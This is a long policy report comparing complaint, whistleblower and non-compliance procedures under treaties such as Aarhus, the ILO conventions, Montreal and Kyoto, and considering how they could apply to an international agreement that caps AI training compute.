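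The government has five months to reply to an admissible complaint. The committee usually holds a hearing, sends both sides its draft findings for comment and then adopts a final version. The findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, which takes place about every four years. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that the findings are not binding in themselves, but become part of the parties' agreed interpretation of the treaty once the meeting endorses them. In 2021, the EU widened access to its own courts after critical findings.

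The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee has received roughly 200 complaints since it began work just over 20 years ago. According to *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel, 2025), it had adopted more than 90 findings on them by 2025 and found a breach in more than half. Bechtel, a lawyer at ClientEarth, a campaign group that uses the procedure, calls the committee arguably the most effective compliance body of any environmental treaty, though few other environmental treaties have tried anything similar.

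In 2017 Friends of the Earth complained that the British government had drafted its main Brexit bill, which would carry EU environmental rules into British law, without properly consulting the public. The committee adopted its findings eight years later, in October 2025. Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that the committee criticised Britain for not routinely consulting the public on draft environmental laws.

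The Meeting of the Parties opened in Geneva a month later. Britain, with EU support, tried to postpone discussion of the committee's findings until the next meeting, in 2029, arguing that governments had had too little time to study them. The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, replied that it had met every deadline, and the previous six meetings had used the same timetable. The EU gave way. Britain still refused to endorse the findings, saying that doing so would mean "constitutional upheaval". Britain had known about the complaint for eight years, though a few weeks is a short time to consider changing how a government drafts its laws. The parties have so far taken decisions by consensus, according to the Council of the EU (2025), so an accused state has a say in its own case. An AI agreement should exclude the accused from the vote.

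The convention's toughest response so far was against Belarus. In 2014 campaigners complained that the country had harassed and detained opponents of a planned nuclear power plant, and the committee agreed in 2017. In August 2021 a Belarusian court dissolved Ecohome, one of the environmental groups involved. The parties decided that October to suspend Belarus's "special rights and privileges" under the convention from February 2022 unless it reversed the closure. Belarus did not reverse it, and left the convention in October 2022. It soon also withdrew from the Human Rights Committee's complaints protocol, after years near the top of that committee's list. The Human Rights Committee can still decide complaints that Belarusians filed in time, and decided 83 of them in 2024, but new victims can no longer complain to it.

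Under Aarhus-style rules, the invented complaint would be admissible. The group would not need a victim, and it could complain about Country A even though it works in Country B. Country A could object that the group had not asked Country A's regulator first, but the committee could proceed if the regulator stalled.

The group would then struggle to get evidence, because the Compliance Committee has no inspectors and cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. Country A could reply that the chips had run at 12% of their top speed, not the assumed 40%, which would put the total just under the limit, and that the logs proving it were secret. The group could not disprove this. An AI committee would need the power to refer a credible complaint to the treaty's inspectors, who could read the logs under managed access and tell the committee only whether the run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

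### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency, founded in 1919, in which unions and employers vote alongside governments. A union or employers' association can file a complaint, called a "representation", that a state is not observing a labour convention it has ratified. The complainant does not have to show that it was harmed or go to court first, and the state accepted the procedure when it joined the ILO.

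The ILO sends the representation to the government, and its Governing Body decides whether it meets the formal conditions. If it does, a committee of three, with one member each from governments, employers and workers, examines it in private. The two sides may first try conciliation within the country. The committee reports to the Governing Body, which can publish the representation and the government's reply if it finds the reply unsatisfactory. ILO experts then monitor what the government does. A serious case can lead to a commission of inquiry.

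Two international union federations used this route against Qatar, where sponsorship rules let private employers stop migrant workers from changing jobs or leaving the country. An ILO committee concluded in March 2014 that Qatar was not doing enough to protect them. Union delegates then filed a formal complaint, which the ILO closed in 2017 after Qatar agreed to reforms. Publicity before the 2022 football World Cup probably helped a good deal. The employers were private, as AI developers often are, and the unions accused the state of failing to control them.

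The research group could not file a representation, because it is neither a union nor an employers' association. It would have to persuade a union to adopt its complaint. A union with members at the data centre might have much better evidence than a satellite could provide, but few AI developers have a union. A rival company might also complain through its trade association.

A separate ILO body, the Committee on Freedom of Association, takes complaints even against states that have not ratified the conventions on union rights, because it treats respect for those rights as a duty of ILO membership. It has handled more than 3,000 cases since 1951. An AI agreement could likewise hold every member to a few basic duties, such as declaring large training runs honestly, and apply stricter ones only to states that accept them.

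| | Human Rights Committee | Aarhus Compliance Committee | ILO representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Individuals | Any person or organisation | Unions and employers' associations |
| Harm to the complainant | Required | Not required | Not required |
| National courts first | Yes, unless slow or ineffective | Taken into account | No |
| State's consent | Separate protocol | Comes with the treaty, with a temporary opt-out | Comes with membership, for conventions the state has ratified |
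| Result | Not binding | Not binding, but endorsement adds legal weight | Not binding, but can lead to an inquiry |
| Research group's complaint | Inadmissible: no individual victim | Admissible, but hard to prove | Inadmissible unless a union or employers' association adopts it |

### Too many complaints

Governments have reasons to resist an open complaints procedure for AI. Millions of people worry about the technology, and a committee might spend its time on unfounded complaints, such as those from people who think a chatbot is spying on them.

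Screening such letters takes a lot of staff time. In *At a Crossroads* (2026), the International Service for Human Rights and other campaign groups put the average at 6.8 hours per complaint before registration. The UN committees registered 408 complaints in 2023. If that was 15% of the total, they processed about 2,700, which would take more than 18,000 hours, or about 11 people working full time for a year. The UN's funding formula doesn't cover this work, because it counts only registered complaints. States have also cut 18 of the posts that support the committees. At the start of 2026, 616 complaints had passed a first screening and were waiting for further analysis or registration, according to OHCHR's *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026).

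Strict conditions on who may complain do not prevent the overload. The Human Rights Committee has the strictest of the three procedures, yet it receives more than half of all complaints to the UN committees. The Aarhus committee accepts complaints from anyone and gets about ten a year. This is probably because almost any injustice can fall under a covenant on civil and political rights, while the Aarhus rights are narrow and technical. An AI committee that heard only complaints about declarations, inspections and incident reports could let anyone complain without being overloaded.

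Even ten complaints a year can overwhelm a committee without money. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of campaign groups, reports in *Aarhus Convention* (2026) that the Aarhus committee now has more cases than it can handle and that complaints can take years. In November 2025 the convention's trust fund held just $20,000 for 2026.

Some screening rules save time without shutting out good complaints. Committees can join similar cases, as the Human Rights Committee did with the 252 Italians. According to the record of the UN's *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), the chairs have also agreed that members may decide repetitive or plainly inadmissible complaints in writing, and that a draft decision stands unless someone objects. An AI committee could require a signed complaint that identifies the run, the rule and the evidence. Complainants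 would have to go to the national authority first, but they could turn to the committee after 30 days instead of going through years of court appeals.

### Campaigns and leaks

Complaints can also be political. A government could pay a friendly institute to accuse its rival, or a developer could use complaints to hinder a competitor. Open countries would suffer most, because a researcher can read planning applications and power contracts much more easily in Virginia than in Inner Mongolia. Human rights complaints partly contradict this, since Belarus received the most at the Human Rights Committee in most recent years. But those complainants knew what had happened to them, whereas an undeclared training run in a closed country may have no witness who dares to report it.

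The treaty could require complainants to name their funders, and the committee could reject abusive complaints and refuse to hear people who repeatedly file them. It should not reject a complaint merely because the complainant has something to gain, since a rival may be the only one with the skill to spot a false declaration. Inspectors would still have to check the facts. The treaty's own analysts could open cases where outsiders cannot, to reduce the bias against open countries.

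Governments that dislike a committee's findings may also try to weaken it. Besides supporting the postponement in 2025, the EU nominated one of its own officials for the Aarhus committee and withdrew the nomination only after campaign groups objected and the chair threatened to resign. An AI treaty should bar serving officials and company employees from its committee and fix the committee's budget for several years at a time.

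Leaks are a greater risk for an AI committee than for most of these treaty bodies. A complaint might contain stolen code, or reveal how many chips a developer has and how efficiently it uses them. The Aarhus committee puts most of its case files online, which would be reckless for an AI committee. An AI committee could instead publish a short summary and keep the evidence in a sealed annex, as long as the complainant could still answer the state's case. British courts have a partial solution for national security cases: a security-cleared lawyer sees the secret material and argues on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it.

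## Hearing complaints against companies, and protecting insiders who report

When unions complained about private employers in Qatar, they had to bring the case against the government. People with a complaint about an AI developer would face the same problem under most treaties, which allow complaints only against states. Some procedures let people complain about a company directly, and these work best when outsiders can see the harm. But if a developer's safety report is false, perhaps only a dozen employees know, so a treaty also has to protect them if they report it.

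### OECD National Contact Points

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are governments' recommendations to companies on matters such as human rights, working conditions and consumer protection. The 52 governments that support them must each run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and hears complaints. Anyone from any country may complain about a company that operates in or from the office's country.

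If a case concerns several countries, their contact points first agree on which will lead. The lead office makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve a closer look. If it accepts the case, it offers mediation, which the company can refuse. It then publishes a final statement, usually with recommendations, and some offices also say whether the company broke the guidelines. Later the office is supposed to check what the company has done.

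Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). They closed 56 cases that year and had accepted 30 of them (54%). They accepted 86% of complaints from campaign groups but only 39% of those from individuals. Seven of the 30 accepted cases ended in agreement, or one in eight of all those closed. The OECD's percentages imply that about 12 cases went to mediation and only three of these ended in agreement, so the other four agreements were presumably reached outside mediation.

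The average case took 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14. Follow-up is also patchy. Contact points had planned it for 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported on only six. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and in the other two cases the office drew no conclusion.

A finding can still matter years later. In 2019 three campaign groups complained to the British contact point about Bonsucro, which certifies sugar as sustainable and had readmitted a Thai company accused of human rights abuses in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in January 2022 the office found that Bonsucro had not made adequate checks. The office contacted both sides again in September 2024, and they resumed talks in January 2025. They later reported an agreement on the underlying complaint, about six years after the groups first complained.

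The case closest to AI concerned Uber. An alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point in April 2021, partly about how Uber blocks drivers' accounts. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber's practices lacked transparency and an effective way to appeal, which mattered more because algorithms helped make the decisions. It recommended changes but could not order Uber to reinstate or pay anyone.

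The OECD's review describes no case against a frontier developer. But in 2026 the OECD published voluntary guidance on responsible AI, which gives complainants a more specific standard to cite. It sets out six steps for companies, from adopting policies to helping repair harm. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance leaves out many of AI's risks but still found it useful.

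China does not support the guidelines, but a contact point can still examine what a Chinese company does in the contact point's own country. The French contact point examined the fashion retailer Shein and found several breaches in 2025, which Shein disputed.

To handle complaints against AI developers, a contact point would need a much shorter deadline and the power to demand documents. Companies that refuse to take part should also face consequences. In 2015 Canada's contact point told China Gold International, a mining company that had ignored a complaint about its mine in Tibet, that its failure to respond would count against it if it sought Canadian trade support.

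### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank has more leverage because it pays for the project. Since 1994 its three-member Inspection Panel has taken requests from groups of two or more people who say a Bank-funded project is harming or will harm them. They must first have raised the problem with Bank staff. Management replies, the Panel decides whether the request qualifies, and the Bank's board normally approves an investigation if the Panel recommends one.

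The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates whether Bank staff followed the Bank's own rules on matters such as resettlement and the environment, so a government cannot block an inquiry by denying that its contractor broke the law. A separate office handles complaints about the Bank's investments in private companies. Residents near a Bank-funded road project in Uganda reported that construction workers were sexually abusing girls. The Bank cancelled its funding for the project in December 2015, before the Panel had finished its investigation.

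Nobody lends to frontier developers on similar terms, but some need a government's permission to buy or export chips. An AI agreement could let affected people ask an independent panel whether the licensing agency had enforced its own conditions. Timing would matter, because a licensing agency loses much of its influence once the chips have arrived, as a lender does once it has paid out the loan.

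### Who may complain under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a regulator about a breach. The regulator must take the complaint "into account" in its supervision, but the article does not give the complainant a right to a decision. EU privacy law gives complainants stronger rights, because they can go to court if they hear nothing from the privacy regulator for three months.

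The public has even less influence over frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets anyone who gives a name and contact details complain about AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. But it excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

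The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about those duties only from companies that have built an AI system on somebody else's model. A firm that sells medical software could complain that the model's developer had skipped a required evaluation, but a patient could not. The firm might also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. Researchers have an indirect route, since the act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

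The AI Office has a third channel for people with a professional connection to a developer. It launched in November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Insiders can stay anonymous and still answer officials' questions through a secure inbox, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. The EU therefore relies mainly on employees and business customers to report model makers that breach their duties.

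### What a whistleblower rule has to settle

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

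Drafters have to decide whom to protect, what those people may report and to whom, and whether any confidentiality agreement they have signed still binds them. The table compares the EU's rules with California's law, the main bill before the US Congress and MIRI's draft treaty.

| | EU | California | US bill (not yet law) | MIRI's draft, Article X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, plus relatives and close associates |
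| What they may report | Breaches of the AI Act | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the state's AI law | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | Treaty violations, or a serious risk of human extinction |
| To whom | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Employer, attorney general or federal authorities | Employer or federal authorities | The international body or any party |
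| Secrecy contracts | Cannot remove the protection | Cannot block a protected report | Cannot remove the protection | Void where they limit a protected report |

California's rule has two large gaps. It doesn't protect an electrician who notices an undeclared hall of chips, because assessing safety risks is not part of an electrician's job. It also protects an employee who reports a danger, rather than a breach of the law, only if the employee reasonably believes that the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Someone who foresaw the July breach of Hugging Face might not have expected that much harm. The federal bill's "substantial and specific" test is easier to meet, and American courts have applied it to government employees for decades.

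EU law protects more kinds of people, but only if it governs their working relationship, according to Koivula and Koch. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract can write to the AI Office anonymously but cannot rely on EU law if they lose their job. Koivula and Koch were also unsure whether the protection covers reports about risks from models that a company uses only internally. EU whistleblowers may go to the authorities without telling their employer first. If they go to the press, they are protected only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have done nothing for three months or the public is in imminent danger.

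Proof often decides these cases. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can hardly tell who is right in such disputes, so the EU makes the employer show that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

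Anonymity gives insiders some protection, though in a small team the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An internal channel is better suited to reporting an honest mistake than a deception that managers ordered.

None of the rules in the table provides a reward, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. According to Koivula and Koch, its programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. Nobody knows how many of those informants would have come forward without payment.

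### The American bill

Three senators from each party introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate in May 2025. In June 2026 two of them, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley tried again in late September by asking for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

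The bill would give people six years to bring a claim and stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far, but argue that it misses some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. (Koch founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.) It would protect reports to American authorities but not to an international inspector.

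### Insiders in the MIRI draft

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, would close that gap. It covers people who in good faith give credible information about hidden chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden training or false declarations. They could report to the new international body, anonymously or by name, or through national channels connected to it. Punishing them or revealing their identity without authority would breach the treaty. Parties would have to offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and help in leaving safely.

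The annotators wrote these provisions because the nuclear regime has nothing similar. The IAEA accepts information from individuals, but neither the NPT nor its inspection agreements protect an informant from a government that retaliates. Refugee law might not help either, since it requires a fear of persecution on particular grounds. The annotators think it may need amending to cover AI whistleblowers.

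Better protection could matter a great deal, because a secret project needs many people to keep quiet. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 200 people each have an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, it falls to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another and a government would choose loyal staff for secret work. Even so, Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective.

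### When the secret belongs to the state

A government can fairly easily void a company's secrecy clause by changing its own contract law. Protecting insiders is much harder if the training run is a military project. Reporting the project to an international body may be a serious crime at home, even if the treaty allows it, unless the country has also changed its criminal law. EU whistleblower law excludes important national security matters for much the same reason. Article X of MIRI's draft forbids criminal action against whistleblowers, but the draft's annotations use the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a model for punishing forbidden research. Under that act, people who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could face execution.

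UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how valuable insiders can be and how much danger they face. Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. The Iraqi government then gave inspectors a huge store of documents and admitted far more about its biological weapons. Kamel returned to Iraq six months later, and gunmen killed him within days. In 2002 the Security Council authorised inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but none had gone before the war began in March 2003.

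Governments may also suspect that a protection scheme is a way to recruit spies. The annotators concede that rewards might look like paying citizens to defect. One precedent they cite for asylum is a 1949 law that lets the CIA bring up to a hundred defectors and their families into the United States each year, which will not reassure the Chinese government.

Governments would be more likely to accept a narrower promise. Each party could state in its criminal law that it is never an offence to tell the treaty body the location, dates and approximate size of a training run. Code, weights and military uses would stay secret. Inspectors need little more than that to know where to go. Once inspectors confirm a report, the treaty body could replace the informant's lost salary and equity instead of paying a bounty. A third country could grant asylum. Some governments would still refuse, and their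 citizens would have only anonymity to protect them.

### Choosing a route

Suppose a developer's safety report says that the company monitors every training run, and an employee knows that it does not. The employee should go to a regulator that can demand documents, which is the AI Office in the EU and the attorney general in California. A contact point could not obtain the records and would probably take more than two years. California's AI law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee in a safety role there would not need to show that 50 people might die. An international body would add little unless the regulator ignored the report.

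An undeclared training run is different, because the government may be helping to hide it. The research group that complained about Country A in the earlier example had satellite images but could not prove how heavily the chips were being used. An engineer with the job logs could show this. If a private company had hidden the run from its own government, the engineer would naturally report it to the national authority. If the government was involved, only the international channel would help, and the engineer would need a way to leave the country. The treaty's analysts should treat such a report as a reason to inspect, not as proof, since a rival's intelligence service could invent one.

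Users harmed by a foreign company's model already hold much of the evidence, so they can complain openly to their own regulators. Canada's privacy regulators began investigating OpenAI in 2023 after a complaint about its use of personal information, and decided that their laws applied to the American company. Their findings, which Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance* dates to 6 May 2026, identified several breaches in the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had retired those models by then, but it agreed to make further changes within three to six months, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

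Three years is longer than the average contact point case takes, but the regulators could apply binding law. Organisations can also complain in several countries at once. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, alleging that it illegally monitored its freelancers. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports the company's reply that workers knew of the practices and had to consent to them.

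People in countries without such a regulator could go to the contact point in the developer's home country. The American contact point received more complaints than any other between 2023 and 2025, so it has experience handling them. An AI agreement could further help people abroad by requiring the developer's national authority to accept complaints from foreigners on the same terms as those from its own citizens, and to reply by a fixed date.

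## Deciding whether a party is in breach, and helping it comply again

A tip from an engineer may lead inspectors to an undeclared training run, but they only establish what happened. Somebody else has to decide whether the run broke the treaty and what the state must do about it. The outcome often depends on who votes, how large a majority they need and how much proof they expect.

### Accusations between states

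Most treaties let one party accuse another, but few parties do. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with doubts about another can ask the OPCW's council to get an explanation from it. If the state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the council may have experts examine the facts. The state can then demand a special session of the council and, if the doubt remains after 60 days, request a special session of all the parties.

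Special sessions of all the parties are rare. The session of June 2018 was the first at a party's request since 2002, according to a British government statement published on Parallel Parliament, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). The United States called the 2002 session to dismiss the organisation's director, not to deal with a breach.

The UN's human rights committees received no complaint from one state against another until 2018. Qatar then accused Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates of racial discrimination, and Palestine accused Israel. Qatar suspended its complaints after its neighbours lifted their blockade in 2021. In aviation, May 2025 was the first time ICAO's council ruled on the substance of a dispute between members. It found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in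 2022. Russia appealed the ruling to the International Court of Justice.

Fear of retaliation and of exposing spies discourages states from making these complaints, just as it discourages them from requesting challenge inspections. The states that did complain were already openly quarrelling with the accused state and had little left to lose. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably accuse each other only after relations had collapsed, when a finding would do the least good. The secretariat should therefore be able to open a case itself.

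### Who decides, and on what proof

| Who decides | Example | Majority needed | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | OPCW investigators in Syria | None; they report facts only | Cannot order a remedy |
| Independent panel | Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch | Three quarters, including majorities of two groups of members | Needs experts whom rivals trust with secrets |
| Political council | IAEA board | Simple majority of those voting | Governments may vote with their allies |
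| All parties | OPCW conference | Two thirds of those voting | Normally meets once a year |
| The two rivals | New START commission | Both must agree | Either can block a finding |
| Court | International Court of Justice | Majority of the judges | Both states must have accepted the court |

The New START commission shows what could happen to a council with only the United States and China as members. Wasil and colleagues write that the American and Russian delegates had settled earlier disputes privately and by consensus. But the commission last met in October 2021, and when the United States formally accused Russia of a breach in January 2023, there was no third member to judge the accusation.

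The IAEA's board has 35 members. Thirteen get their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and all the member states elect the other 22. A simple majority can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA's board can report a state if inspectors cannot rule out that it has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The board does not have to prove diversion, so a state that refuses access can't avoid being reported by pointing to the lack of evidence.

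This rule would help with the hypothetical complaint against Country A, which kept its developer's logs secret. A council could report Country A for failing to account for the chip-hours, without proving that the training run exceeded its limit. That would be hard on a government with lawful military work in the same building, so Country A should first have a chance to show inspectors the logs under managed access.

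### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report each year on ozone-depleting chemicals, and their procedure for handling breaches is meant more to correct them than to punish them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) gives three ways to start a case. A party can send the secretariat a written complaint about another party, with supporting information. The secretariat can raise a problem it notices in a party's figures. A party can also report itself if it has made its best efforts and still can't comply.

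If another party complains, the secretariat sends the accused country a copy within two weeks. The country has three months to reply, and the case must go to the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint, even if the country has not replied. In practice, nearly all cases come from the secretariat or from the country itself, because missing reports and excess consumption show up in the yearly figures.

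The Implementation Committee consists of ten parties, elected for two years with seats spread across the regions. It normally meets twice a year and seeks an "amicable solution". The committee asks a country that missed its limit to explain why, and can gather information there only at the country's invitation. The result is usually a plan of action with a consumption limit for each year and measures such as import quotas. The committee recommends the plan to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. A country involved in a case may take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the committee's recommendations.

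The committee also exchanges information with the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to replace the chemicals, train technicians and run licensing systems. If a factory still needs new equipment, the fund can pay for it while the committee checks whether the country is keeping to its yearly limits.

The parties keep a list of three kinds of response. They can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and to receive funding. They typically offer help and issue a caution in the same decision, warning that they may stop others from supplying the country with the chemical if it misses the plan's limits.

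The procedure still depends on governments agreeing who sits on the committee. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental talks, reported that a dispute over the Eastern European nominee held up the parties' annual meeting in November 2025. The parties had to call an extraordinary meeting and did not settle the membership until July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

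Helping countries comply also takes money. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimated that it would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* reports that the parties agreed on $695 million. That is 28% less than the fund had for 2024 to 2026. With less help to offer, a committee will find it harder to get countries to accept its plans.

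### Russia misses the deadline

Industrialised countries had to stop producing CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they would miss the date. Russia's economy had shrunk drastically since the Soviet Union broke up, and its factories could not afford to switch.

The secretariat treated the statement as a self-report and passed it to the Implementation Committee, which asked for figures and a detailed plan. That December the parties backed international funding for Russia and asked it for yearly progress reports. They also restricted its exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states, because Russian CFCs were already reaching the black market in the West. The parties adopted the decision despite Russia's objection to the restriction.

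Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, which serves developing countries. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund then closely tied to the World Bank, paid instead, but linked its money to the committee's view of whether Russia was cooperating. This gave Russia a reason to answer the committee's questions. Ten donor countries later helped pay to close the last CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. In 2002 the parties noted that Russia's figures for the previous year showed a complete phase-out.

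Russia was about five years late, but it stayed in the treaty and finished phasing out CFCs. It received money because it admitted the problem early, and the export limit kept its surplus from undercutting other producers. Complying was probably easier because CFCs were an old product with known substitutes. A government that had fallen behind on AI safety would have to give up something it expected to become more valuable.

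### The emissions that no party reported

Self-reporting works less well if producers hide their activity from their own government, or if the government doesn't want to know about it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. Countries were declaring almost no production, so emissions should have fallen each year as leaks from old refrigerators and foam shrank.

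EIA investigators then contacted Chinese foam makers, and people at 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest, because most of the world is too far from a suitable measuring station.

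No party filed a complaint against China. The parties' 2018 decision about the emissions named no country and asked anyone with relevant information to send it in. China inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions were about a quarter below their average for 2014 to 2018, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

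The emissions fell without a formal accusation, which supporters of the Montreal procedure can fairly call a success. But scientists, not the reporting system, uncovered the breach, and they published six years after the rise began. A similar discrepancy remains unexplained. KT Press reported in November 2026 that countries' figures for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and industrial by-product, do not match measurements of the air.

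Neutral scientists can't monitor AI development by sampling the atmosphere, as they can with ozone-depleting gases. An AI agreement that copied the Montreal procedure would therefore need to pay for other independent evidence from the start, such as satellite images and electricity data, so that its secretariat could open a case when the evidence contradicted a party's declaration.

### Kyoto's fixed penalty

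The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. Its parties created a compliance committee with two branches, one to give advice and an enforcement branch that worked much like a court. The enforcement branch had ten members who served as individuals. It took cases mainly from expert review teams, held hearings and followed fixed deadlines that added up to about 35 weeks. If the members could not agree, a decision needed the support of three quarters of those voting, including majorities of both the members from industrialised countries and the other members.

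The penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was also fixed:

deduction from the next period's allowance = 1.3 × tonnes over the limit

A country that emitted 700 million tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 would lose 910 million tonnes from its next allowance. The extra 30% was meant to stop countries from delaying cuts without penalty. The country would also have to write a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell emission permits.

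The branch dealt well with small cases. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because the country's system for counting emissions was inadequate. Greece repaired the system and regained the right to trade that November.

Canada was a much bigger problem. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but its emissions had risen well above the 1990 level. The government estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave the required year's notice in December 2011 and left the protocol on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first period ended. The enforcement branch therefore never ruled on whether Canada had exceeded its limit.

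The penalty had a weakness even for countries that stayed, because it reduced an allowance that the offender still had to negotiate. A country expecting a deduction could hold out for a looser limit. Japan and Russia remained parties but accepted no limit for the second period, so they had no allowance to deduct from. Under the protocol, binding penalties also required an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

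For AI, the same formula would give odd results. If Country A had a yearly allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer used 3 × 10²⁶, the deduction would be 2.6 × 10²⁶, more than two and a half years' allowance, but the developer would still have the model. An AI agreement would have to cover the finished weights as well as future training. It should also state that a party remains liable for breaches committed before it leaves, because a developer would otherwise have time for several large training runs during a year's notice.

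### Naming the attackers in Syria

Until 2017 a joint body of the UN and the OPCW investigated who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council. OPCW inspectors could still establish that an attack had happened, but not who was responsible.

Britain and ten other countries called the special session of June 2018 to change this. The session adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. Supporters of the decision relied on a clause that lets the parties decide any matter within the convention's scope.

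Opponents proposed five amendments, all of which were rejected. The decision then passed by 82 votes to 24, with China, India and Russia among those against, according to OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Another 26 countries abstained, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count. If they had, support would have been 62% and the proposal would have failed. In November, Russia and its allies backed a proposal to curb the new power, but it was defeated by 82 votes to 30 (Reuters, 2018).

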